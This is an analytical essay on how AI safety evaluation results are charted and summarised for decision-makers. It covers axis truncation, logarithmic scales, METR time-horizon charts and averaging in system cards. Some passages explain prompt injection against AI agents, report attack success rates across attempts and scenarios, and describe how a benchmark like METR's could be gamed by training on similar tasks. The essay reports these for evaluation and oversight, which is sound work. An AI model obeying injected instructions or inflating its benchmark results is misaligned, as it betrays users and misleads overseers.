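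If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, this comes to 50%, and the board can learn nearly everything it needs from the measured rate, because it only needs to know which side of the threshold the true rate is more likely to be on. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad, it comes to about 1%. The board then needs to know how bad the true rate could plausibly be, so the upper end of the confidence interval should be the most visible number in the figure. Two standard errors above the measured rate is about 7.2% for A and 6.7% for B. If the figure shows those upper ends against a line at 7%, the board can see at once that A is the problem.

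The figure of 100 is invented, and nobody has a reliable one. A company would probably choose a lower figure than the public would, because it bears most of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a disaster. Testing A on another 4,600 prompts would remove much of the doubt and might cause only a short delay, but a board that sees only "5%" and "6%" has no reason to ask for more testing.

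### Signals and noise on hospital dashboards

Hospital boards face a similar choice when they decide which bad numbers to investigate. One tool for this is the *control chart*, which shows results with a line for the average and limits on either side for ordinary variation, typically two or three standard deviations from the average. If the results follow a bell curve, about 5% of them fall outside the two-standard-deviation limits by chance, and about 0.3% fall outside the three-standard-deviation limits. Schmidtke and colleagues argue that the limits should reflect the costs of investigating and of not investigating, which is the expected-cost argument again.

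One of the board papers included a line chart of patients readmitted to hospital each month. The peak in December stands out. When the researchers redrew the chart as a control chart with limits at three standard deviations, the peak fell within ordinary variation, and a low point in May became more noticeable.

Few directors saw charts of that kind. The 30 papers, from May 2013 to April 2014, contained 589 charts about quality and safety. Only 88 of them, or 15%, showed the role of chance, 72 with control limits and 16 with error bars. Only six of the 72 control charts specified where the limits were. The study's abstract gives a figure of 6%, but that divides the 88 by all 1,488 charts, including charts on finance and staffing that the researchers did not check for this. Thirteen of the 30 papers had no chart that showed chance. Of the charts that did not show chance, 159 had a line for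 a target or other outside standard, so directors could more often see that a result had missed its target than whether the miss could be due to chance.

Control charts help people notice unusual results, but help them less with the decision that follows. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017), in *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers*, ran two experiments with lay people and hospital staff. They compared league tables with funnel charts, which are control charts whose limits narrow as the sample grows, for judging hospitals against each other. For tracking changes over time, they compared the same kind of chart with and without control limits. Participants identified unusual results more accurately with control charts, but had only limited success in applying what they had seen to harder questions, such as where to go for treatment or whether to investigate, and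 a safety board has to answer questions of this harder kind.

The format of a chart can still affect decisions. Godavitarne and Robertson describe a 2004 study by Marshall and colleagues, who presented death rates as league tables and as control charts. Readers of the league tables singled out more units for investigation than necessary. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, cite one randomised trial in which control charts reduced infections caught in hospital and another in which they reduced adverse events in surgery. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* summarises a survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues (2009), which found that hospitals whose boards used a dashboard with national benchmarks had better scores for care and lower mortality. The survey is weaker evidence, because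 well-run hospitals may be more likely to have good dashboards.

Boards can also change what they read fairly quickly. Schmidtke and colleagues ran a trial that offered half of a group of English hospitals training in control charts, with 90-minute sessions for board members and three-hour sessions for analysts. During a national campaign to promote the charts, the share of control charts in board papers rose by 29 percentage points in the hospitals with training and by 30 in the others. With only 15 hospitals, the trial could not show whether the training helped, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect ran from −34 to +52 points.

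### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known argument about charts and safety decisions concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber-like rings called O-rings failed to seal in hot gas.

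Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA. On the afternoon before the launch, its engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly or not at all. In a few hours they put together 13 or 14 charts, some typed and some handwritten, and faxed them to NASA for a conference call that evening.

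According to testimony that the commission collected, the charts covered the history of *erosion*, in which hot gas ate into an O-ring, and *blow-by*, in which gas got past one, as well as laboratory and ground tests. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, presented a chart of the main concerns about the joint, unchanged from an earlier presentation in Washington, and a handwritten chart about the effects of cold. He described the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, when the engineers had calculated that the O-rings were at 53°F. Blow-by had left grease between the rings that was "black just like coal". Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more of it, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

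In its last charts, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. One senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they rejoined the call, Thiokol's managers described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching.

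Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts for the decision to launch Challenger. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote his case at length, from his book *Visual Explanations*, before they answer it. The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, and none plotted damage against temperature. They also left out the flights without damage, which are needed to tell whether damage was more common in the cold. Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have shown, which plots an index of O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. The flight at 53°F scores 11, the highest value, and the flight at 75°F scores 4. If the engineers had shown such a plot, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

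Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn the chart. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, along with other data, but received nothing. The engineers had O-ring temperatures for just two flights. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he also knew firsthand what data the engineers had.

The reply also criticizes both axes of Tufte's chart. The temperature axis breaks the rule about comparing like with like, because it mixes calculated O-ring temperatures for two flights with air temperatures for the rest. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64°F and the O-rings were at 53°F, a difference that could change how the plot looks. The damage axis combines erosion, heating and blow-by in one index, although the engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, which meant that an O-ring had not sealed in time.

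Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte misunderstood the engineers' role. The engineers did recommend against the launch, and at first their managers agreed. They argued that a launch below 30°F was far outside anything the shuttle had been through, but did not claim to have proved that cold caused blow-by. Normally that argument would have been enough, because the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. That night the burden of proof was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission, adding that they could not.

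Tufte was right that the flights without damage belonged in the argument, but his confidence that a better chart would have stopped the launch is hard to justify. With only 24 earlier flights, none near freezing, no plot could have proved that the joint would fail, and the NASA managers seemed to want proof. *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a page from a University of Wisconsin–Madison course on visualisation, criticises Tufte's plot for finding a pattern in very little data. Its author thinks the main lesson is that poor reasoning about a decision can override good analysis and presentation.

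The senior officials who approved the launch did not hear about that evening's argument. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level and did not mention it to the programme manager when they spoke later that night. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Better charts could not have helped them, because nobody passed the evidence on to them.

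### Which journal norms carry over

Several habits of scientific publishing suit safety figures. Scientists give the number of cases, define their error bars, describe their methods and, at their best, report disappointing results too. A board needs this information even more than a scientist does, because it has fewer other ways to get it. The information should be on the chart or beside it, since a director with 40 charts to read is unlikely to search an appendix.

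The ordinary significance test is poorly suited to safety decisions. Researchers who use it assume there is no effect unless results at least as extreme as theirs would be rare without one. The conventional threshold is less than 5% of the time. This guards against authors who are too eager to announce a discovery. But a developer testing its own model for danger usually hopes to find nothing, so the convention favours the result it wants.

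Suppose an old model fails on 20 of 400 prompts and a new one fails on 28 of 400. The failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, but a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time if the models were equally safe. The developer can truthfully report "no significant increase", yet the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, which would more than double the failure rate. The fewer prompts a developer uses, the easier it is to report no significant change. Thiokol's engineers were overruled under a similar burden of proof, because they had too little data to prove that the cold was dangerous.

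A board can reverse the default by asking the developer to show that the failure rate has not risen by more than, say, one percentage point. With 400 prompts per model, the developer could not show that even if both models scored exactly 5%. It would need about 3,700 prompts per model. The burden then falls on the developer, which can run more tests.

But under that standard, a developer that reports a hundred test results will miss a strict margin on some of them by chance, and a board that investigates every miss will waste time, which control charts are meant to prevent. The board or regulator, not the person who draws the chart, should decide how strict to be by weighing the harm of investigating a chance result against the harm of overlooking a real problem.

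Scientists also tend to leave readers to decide what to do about a result. The hospital experiments suggest that boards need more help, but whoever provides it gains influence over the decision. In their survey of board papers, Schmidtke and colleagues suggested adding notes that point out unusual results on control charts, at least at first, but worried that the notes might overshadow the data. This is more worrying when the person writing the notes works for a company that wants to release the model. A board can reduce that person's influence by fixing the threshold and the margin for error before it sees any results.

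## Where should the axis start, and when is a logarithmic scale fair?

A board can use a threshold only if it can see how far a result is from it, and that depends partly on the chart's axis. The usual rule is that bars start at zero, but authorities have never agreed about line charts. Since 2015, several groups of researchers have tested how readers are affected when the axis doesn't start at zero.

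### What truncated axes do to readers

In *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) tested four common chart distortions on people recruited online. Participants rated the difference between bars as greater when the axis did not start at zero. The researchers compared single pairs of deceptive and sound charts, so their choice of data may have affected the result.

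Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that 83.5% of participants across five studies saw differences as larger on truncated bar charts. Teaching people about truncation did not remove the effect, and skill at reading graphs did not predict its strength. Doctoral students in quantitative fields were susceptible too, though slightly less than humanities students when nobody had warned them. On this evidence, a director's technical expertise gives only a little protection.

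In *Truncating the Y-Axis*, Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) tested whether truncating the axis misleads readers less in line charts than in bar charts. In their first experiment, 40 people each saw 48 charts, half with bars and half with lines, on axes that started at 0%, 25% or 50%. The first and last values differed by 12.5% or 25%. Participants rated how different the values were, or how quickly they were changing, on a five-point scale. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting it at 50% raised it further. Truncation exaggerated the change about as much in line charts as in bar charts.

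Designers often compromise by cutting the axis and marking the cut, as the 1915 committee recommended for curves. In the second experiment, 32 people saw ordinary truncated bars, bars with a visible break and bars that faded out at the bottom. The marks made no clear difference to the ratings. The result was borderline statistically significant, so the marks may have a small effect, but a designer can't rely on a break symbol to undo the exaggeration.

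In the third experiment, 25 people estimated the first and last values before rating the change. They did not reliably overestimate the change, however much of the axis was missing, but they still rated it as more severe when more was missing. This weakens the defence that a truncated chart is fair as long as it shows the numbers. A director could read scores of 69 and 75 correctly and still get the impression that the new model is much safer.

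A truncated axis exaggerates differences, but *Graph Construction* (Witt, 2019) found that showing the full range makes them look too small. Witt simulated test scores for two groups and drew each result on three axes: one from 0 to 100, one as narrow as the data allowed, and one covering between one and two *standard deviations*, a measure of how much individual scores vary. College students then judged whether each chart showed no effect or a small, medium or big one. By a convention in psychology, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations is big.

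On the full range, the students called 86% of the effects null or small, although half were medium or big. On the narrowest range, they called 49% of the effects big, although only a quarter were. They did best on the range in between, and Witt recommends an axis that covers about 1.5 standard deviations. Her five experiments had only 9 to 20 students each, but every student made 480 judgements.

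In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) asked 122 participants questions with right and wrong answers instead of collecting impressions. The participants looked at bar charts of monthly profits in two years. Some compared or estimated the gaps between the years, and others did the same for the proportional changes. Truncation made almost no difference when people compared gaps, because cutting the same amount off the bottom of every bar does not change which gap is larger. When people compared proportional changes, truncation did no harm as long as the larger change still looked larger. A deeper cut that made the smaller change look larger reduced the share of correct answers by about 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5).

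Such a reversal could easily occur in safety data. Suppose a new model's success rate rises from 60% to 75% on one cyberattack test and from 40% to 48% on another. The first increase is proportionally larger, at 25% compared with 20%. If the bars start at 30%, the first pair is 30 and 45 units high, and the second is 10 and 18. The bars then grow by 50% and 80%, so the second increase looks larger. With these numbers, any baseline above about 17% reverses the order.

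Long and Kay conclude that a designer who knows how readers will use a chart can choose a baseline to suit that use. If the use is uncertain, they think a fixed truncated axis is probably inappropriate. Some readers of a system card compare gaps and others compare ratios, so its bars should normally start at zero. Designers have more freedom to choose the baseline when a chart is made for a single board decision.

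The evidence consistently shows that truncation makes differences seem larger. But none of these experiments asked anyone to make a safety decision, and Correll and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future research, so it is unknown how often truncation would change a board's vote.

### Choosing the quantity before the baseline

An axis that includes zero can also mislead. In 2015, the magazine *National Review* tweeted a chart of global temperature on an axis that started at 0°F, which made the warming trend illegible. Correll and colleagues set it beside a Fox News chart that left zero off the axis and exaggerated a tax rate's rise of 4.6 percentage points. The second bar was six times as tall as the first, although the second rate was only 1.13 times the first.

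Charts of safety results near 100% have the same problem as the temperature chart. Suppose Model A refuses 99.0% of harmful requests and Model B refuses 99.8%. On a chart ten centimetres tall that runs from 0% to 100%, the two bars differ by 0.8 millimetres. But the failure rates are 1.0% and 0.2%, so A fails five times as often. If real requests resemble the test, A will fail on 10,000 of every million harmful requests and B will fail on 2,000.

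A designer who noticed the problem might start the refusal bars at 98.5%. The difference would then be visible, but readers would get a third impression of its size.

| Quantity and baseline | Height of A's bar | Height of B's bar | Taller bar ÷ shorter bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, from 0% | 99.0 | 99.8 | 1.01 |
| Refusals, from 98.5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Failures, from 0% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 |

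The chart that starts at 98.5% has a lie factor of 99.0 ÷ 0.5, or 198, far worse than Tufte's "extreme example". Yet it still understates how much more often A fails. Starting the bars at 98.8% would make one five times as tall as the other, and the designer could make the ratio as large as they liked by moving the baseline closer to 99.0%.

The designer should plot failures instead of adjusting the baseline on a chart of refusals, because the harm comes from failures. Bars that show failures can start at zero, with a lie factor of 1, and make the fivefold difference obvious. The designer should therefore decide which quantity to plot before deciding where the axis starts.

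The right quantity to show depends on the decision. A board considering a release needs to know how much harm to expect, which depends on the failure rate, the number of harmful requests and the damage each failure does. An engineer testing a new filter may care more about the ratio, since a filter that removes four-fifths of failures is good whatever the starting rate.

Comparing failure rates can exaggerate a difference too. Rates of 0.010% and 0.002% differ by a factor of five, but they amount to 100 and 20 failures per million. That gap may be trivial if the failures are rude jokes, but serious if they are working instructions for a weapon. Printing the expected count beside the rate helps a board see whether a large ratio means a large amount of harm.

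Witt's rule does not work well for rare failures either. On a pass-or-fail test, the standard deviation depends on the failure rate, and for A and B together it is about 7.7 percentage points. Their failure rates differ by 0.8 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call negligible. On an axis 1.5 standard deviations long, the difference would fill about 7% of the height. Witt limits the rule to fields that judge effects by their standard deviation. Her broader principle, that large effects should look large and small ones small, still applies to safety data, but someone has to decide what counts as large.

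Designers can also cut off the top of a scale, as Anthropic did in a figure on self-preference, a model's bias in favour of itself or its relatives, in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic notes in the caption that the plot stops far short of the 10-point maximum. If bars start at zero, cutting off the top keeps them in proportion to each other, so the lie factor does not detect it. But the cut makes the bias look larger in absolute terms. A bias of 0.2 points, for instance, would fill 40% of an axis that stopped at 0.5 but only 2% of one that ran to 10.

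Anthropic's choice is defensible, because small differences between models would be hard to see on the full scale, and the caption discloses the cut. But the experiments with broken axes suggest that disclosure may do little to change a reader's impression. A more useful note would state how large the bias must be to affect the use of the model's judgements, because a reader who knows that the scale goes up to 10 still can't tell whether 0.2 is a problem.

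### What a logarithmic scale shows and hides

European rules for investment funds require linear axes on performance charts, but AI results often cover such a wide range that a linear axis would crowd most of them together near the bottom. A logarithmic scale spreads them out because it gives equal ratios equal space.

The best-known example comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Its chart plots each model's *time horizon* against the model's release date. The horizon is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people do a set of tasks to find out how long they take, and then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

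chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists estimates of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (released in December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Where these points appear on a chart depends heavily on the scale.

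| Model | Time horizon | Height on a linear axis from 0 to 12 hours | Height on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 40 minutes | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 25% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 100% | 95% |

On the linear axis, most of the progress seems to come at the end, because the second step added nine hours and the first added just over two. On the logarithmic axis, the steps are almost equal, because the horizon grew by a factor of 4.5 and then by a factor of 4. Both charts are accurate. The linear one shows how many hours of work models have gained, and the logarithmic one shows the rate of growth.

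The logarithmic scale also makes changes in that rate easier to see. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic axis, the later line is about twice as steep as the earlier one. On a linear axis, growth at either rate curves sharply upwards, and a reader would struggle to see when the pace changed.

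Suppose a board has decided that models with a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, need stronger safeguards. On a linear axis from 0 to 40, a model at 12 hours is less than a third of the way to the threshold, which therefore looks distant. But if horizons grow tenfold a year, models will reach it in about six months, and if they grow threefold, in about 13 months. A logarithmic chart lets the board extend the line and estimate when it would cross the threshold, although growth may not continue at the same pace.

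The disadvantage is that a logarithmic scale makes large differences look small. A reader who does not notice the scale may think a straight line shows the horizon growing by a fixed amount, when it keeps multiplying. Reports in February 2026 put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours rather than 12. That difference of two and a half hours of skilled work takes up less than 3% of the height of an axis from 1 to 1,000 minutes.

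Intervals are also hard to judge on a logarithmic scale. If a model's estimate were 12 hours with an interval from 6 to 24, the two arms of the error bar would look equally long, even though the upper one would cover 12 hours and the lower one 6. A board worried about underestimating a model needs to look at the upper arm, which the scale shrinks more.

### How people misread METR's chart

A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model fails half the time. The model may finish such a task much sooner than a person would. The term may lead readers to think, wrongly, that the model can work reliably for that long without help. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg warns readers of his own version of the chart that the benchmark covers only the tasks METR tested, not every job of the same duration.

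Single data points have attracted too much attention. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as GPT-5.2, the previous record holder, released two months earlier. According to Understanding AI, this one result did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should watch the slope.

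That advice is sensible for planning but less so for a board deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The slope is uncertain too, because any recent change in it depends on the newest models, which have the widest intervals. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. One more success or failure changes the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. The post adds that the task topics are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, even by accident, and raise its horizon.

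METR has tried to reduce the noise by adding tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks of eight hours or more. The additions narrowed the intervals for recent models. But 31 tasks are few for estimating horizons of 12 hours and beyond, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

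The chart also goes out of date quickly. METR publishes its estimates on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that it may measure a model some time after release or skip it entirely. Poleg's version, drawn from METR's data on 26 models, ends in April 2026. Since then, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. A board using that version in December 2026 would have to guess where the line had gone in the previous eight months, and a small error on a logarithmic axis could amount to many hours of work.

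### Failure rates on a logarithmic scale

A logarithmic axis can also help when failure rates range from 10% for one model to 0.01% for another. It would clearly separate Models A and B, at 1.0% and 0.2%, and would put the same distance between two models at 0.010% and 0.002%, because the rates in each pair differ by a factor of five.

A logarithmic scale can also mislead, because it shows every halving of a failure rate as the same distance, however many failures are prevented. Halving a rate from 10% to 5% prevents 50,000 failures per million harmful requests, while halving it from 0.02% to 0.01% prevents 100. A developer could use the scale to make a trivial improvement look as impressive as a major one, or to make a serious deterioration look small.

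A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it also cannot show the observed failure rate of a model that never failed in testing. If a designer puts that model at the bottom of the chart, its apparent lead over the others depends on where the axis happens to end. The designer should mark the model as a special case and plot the highest failure rate the test cannot rule out.

A logarithmic scale is fair to a board when the decision depends on ratios or growth rates and the axis has labels in ordinary units, such as one minute, one hour and one day. When the decision depends on total harm, the board also needs the expected number of failures or a linear version of the chart.

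### The complaint about Claude Opus 4.8

A Reddit user accused Anthropic of using a logarithmic horizontal axis to hide a jump in capability in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which the company published in May 2026. The user cited a chart on page 195. Anthropic's June revision of the card has no chart on that page, but page 196 has one with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which is probably the one the user meant.

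The chart shows results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the SWE-bench Verified coding test, at different levels of reasoning effort. The vertical axis shows the share of problems the model solved, and the horizontal axis shows the average number of tokens, or small pieces of text, it produced per task. In the caption, Anthropic says that the horizontal scale is logarithmic and that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matches the best performance of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at maximum effort.

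The reader's charge does not hold as stated, because a logarithmic horizontal axis moves points sideways without changing their heights, so it cannot hide a rise in the share of problems solved. Anthropic also gives the best scores in a table, with 69.2% of problems solved by Opus 4.8 and 64.3% by Opus 4.7. Zvi's commentary on the release, *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes the model's benchmark numbers as going "modestly up", with a few substantial gains.

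The logarithmic axis makes the improvement in efficiency look smaller. Suppose Opus 4.8 needed 10,000 tokens per task to match what Opus 4.7 did with 80,000. The saving would take up 70% of the width on a linear axis from 0 to 100,000, but 45% on a logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 100,000. However, the logarithmic axis spreads out the low-effort results, which a linear axis would crowd together at the left.

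This chart is about coding, so misreading it would have little direct effect on a safety decision. A similar chart for a cyberattack test would matter more, because more people could afford an attack if the model needed an eighth of the tokens. For that test, the developer should report the saving in tokens as a plain number, along with the score.

The point on the axis where a reader compares two models can matter more than the type of scale. On ProgramBench, a test in which models rebuild software from a compiled program and its documentation, Anthropic gave each model a budget of one to five working sessions. Opus 4.8 scored 79% with one session and 88% with five, while Opus 4.7 scored 71% and 84%. Opus 4.8's lead was eight points with one session and four points with five. For a dangerous capability, a board needs to see the score at the largest budget tested and whether it was still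 rising there.

### Thresholds and the smallest difference that matters

Correll and colleagues argue that no axis is neutral, because there is no general truth about how important a difference should look. They reject a simple division of charts into honest and dishonest, and want designers to choose the range according to the size of the effects that matter. For a safety figure, designers can base that choice on the decision the figure informs.

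Some charts have a natural reference point other than zero, such as the expected value on a control chart or the long-term average on a climate chart. On a safety chart, the natural reference point is often the threshold. If a board requires further safeguards above a failure rate of 0.5%, a line at 0.5% lets readers see at once that Model A, at 1.0%, is above the threshold and Model B, at 0.2%, is below it.

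The range can follow from the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose the board would ask for more testing if the failure rate moved by 0.1 percentage points. The share of the chart's height that this change takes up is

smallest difference that matters ÷ range of the axis

A change of 0.1 percentage points takes up about 8% of the height of an axis from 0% to 1.2%, which is easy to see. On a refusal chart from 0% to 100%, it takes up 0.1% of the height, or a tenth of a millimetre on a chart ten centimetres tall. An axis from 0% to 0.15% would have the opposite fault, because the same change would fill two-thirds of the height even if it barely mattered.

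The developer could justify the choice of range in a sentence under the chart, such as "The axis runs from 0% to 1.2% because the board treats a change of 0.1 percentage points as important." Directors could then challenge the reason, which is hard to do when the software chose the range by default. Witt notes that many programs automatically choose the narrowest range that fits the data.

The board should set this difference and the threshold in advance. Otherwise, a developer could call only large differences important and use a wide axis that makes bad results look small. The board should also keep the same range from one release to the next unless someone gives a reason to change it. If the range changed, a failure rate could double while its bar stayed the same height.

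Some thresholds are not numbers, so a chart cannot show them directly. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic describes its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons as the point at which a model can replace scarce human experts. No single test measures that. A developer could draw a line at human specialists' score on a related test, but it would have to label the line as a comparison with those specialists. A model could score above the line without being able to replace them, or score below it and still be dangerous.

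## What can an average, a total score or a traffic light hide?

A bar chart can start at zero and have a sensible threshold, yet still show a number that blends very good results with bad ones. Most headline safety figures come from *aggregation*, which means combining many results into one number. Developers can't avoid it, because a single test may produce thousands of answers. But every way of combining results discards information, and sometimes the decision depends on what was discarded.

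### Averages over categories

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten equally large categories of harmful request. The model refuses everything in nine of them and 95% of requests in the tenth. Its average refusal rate is

(9 × 100% + 95%) ÷ 10 = 99.5%

The average failure rate is 0.5%, but the rate in the weak category is 5%. A model that failed on 0.5% of requests in every category would have the same average but need a different fix.

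The number a board needs depends on where the harm comes from. If ordinary users cause failures by accident, the expected harm depends on an average weighted by how often people make each kind of request. Someone looking for a weakness will go straight to the weak category, so the average is a poor measure of that risk. The average in a published test often measures neither risk, because its weights come from the number of test cases in each category.

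Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of what an average can hide. It concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. The security company Gray Swan found that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 1.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. Beside that figure, Anthropic gave the rates by category: 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Computer use can therefore have had at most about a quarter of the weight in the 1.0% average. The same chart includes a competitor's model, Qwen 3.8, which Gray Swan did not test on computer use, so its overall rate covers a different mix of tests.

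Prose can average results too. In the executive summary of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic wrote that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it works as an agent, but that safeguards close "the gap between the models in practice". The card has results with safeguards for three such settings. These are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning:

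| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Browser use | 4.2% | 0.5% |

In browser use, Opus 4.8 was more robust even without safeguards. In the other two settings, safeguards narrowed the gap in percentage points, but attacks on Opus 4.8 still succeeded about five and eight times as often as attacks on the other model. In the section on coding, Anthropic acknowledged a "slight regression" and argued that Opus 4.8 better balances stopping attacks with avoiding false alarms. A director who read only the summary would have had no reason to ask about computer use.

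### Averages over attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Independence is a strong assumption. If every target has the same 1% chance of giving way on each attempt, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will break into about 63% of them. If one target in a hundred always gives way and the rest never do, the average success rate is also 1%, but the attacker will only ever break into that 1% of targets. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than the formula predicts, if the developer measured the 1% on first attempts.

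A test with Gray Swan's automated attacker shows how far results can depart from the formula. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.68% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in practically all 40 scenarios. It actually succeeded in 27, because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios. The same test can be reported as "2.68%" or "27 of 40", which give very different impressions.

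The formula works better when successes are very rare. In Gray Swan's other test, five of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07%. The formula predicts 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15, which are the rates Anthropic reported.

The ranking of two models can depend on how many attempts an attacker makes. In the coding test for the May card, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8, about three times the 2.34% rate against the older Opus 4.7. After 200 attempts, the two models were about equally vulnerable, and the attacker had succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 24 with Opus 4.7.

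Counting breached scenarios can also mislead, because a single success can change the total. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its safeguards for Opus 4.8, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios breached rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. In a footnote, Anthropic traced the rise to one scenario, where successes went from zero to one in 200 attempts. In the September card, the company printed the success rate per attempt beside a count such as "27/40", which makes it easier to see how few scenarios a percentage is based on.

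An average over attempts may even mix two models. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, like those on Fable 5, send some requests to Opus 4.8, and in the coding test they sent 95% of requests to that model. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is a fair measure of the product that people use, but it is close to meaningless as a measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance to attack.

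### Right once or right every time

Repetition also matters when nobody is attacking, because people may leave an agent to do the same job thousands of times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each of the benchmark's 544 questions six times. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

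The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it tried each of the four variants in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86%.

The calculation is strict about occasional errors. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct is

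C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on that question by the usual measure and 33% by this one. Small gaps between models therefore widen. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

The independence assumption fails here as well. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time because it tended to miss the same questions repeatedly. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Kelly and colleagues did not study attacks, but if safety failures follow the same pattern, an attacker will gain more by rewording a request than by repeating it.

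The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are on everyday tasks. Its overall score can also hide large differences between types of question. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 69% on consistency overall, but 93% in mathematics and 48% on questions about images.

### One index for many tests

Composite indices combine results from tests that may have little in common. Anthropic uses one, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, to help judge whether AI progress is speeding up. It is the company's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, and relies on *item response theory*, a method from the design of exams. The method gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, so that in its usual form

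expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

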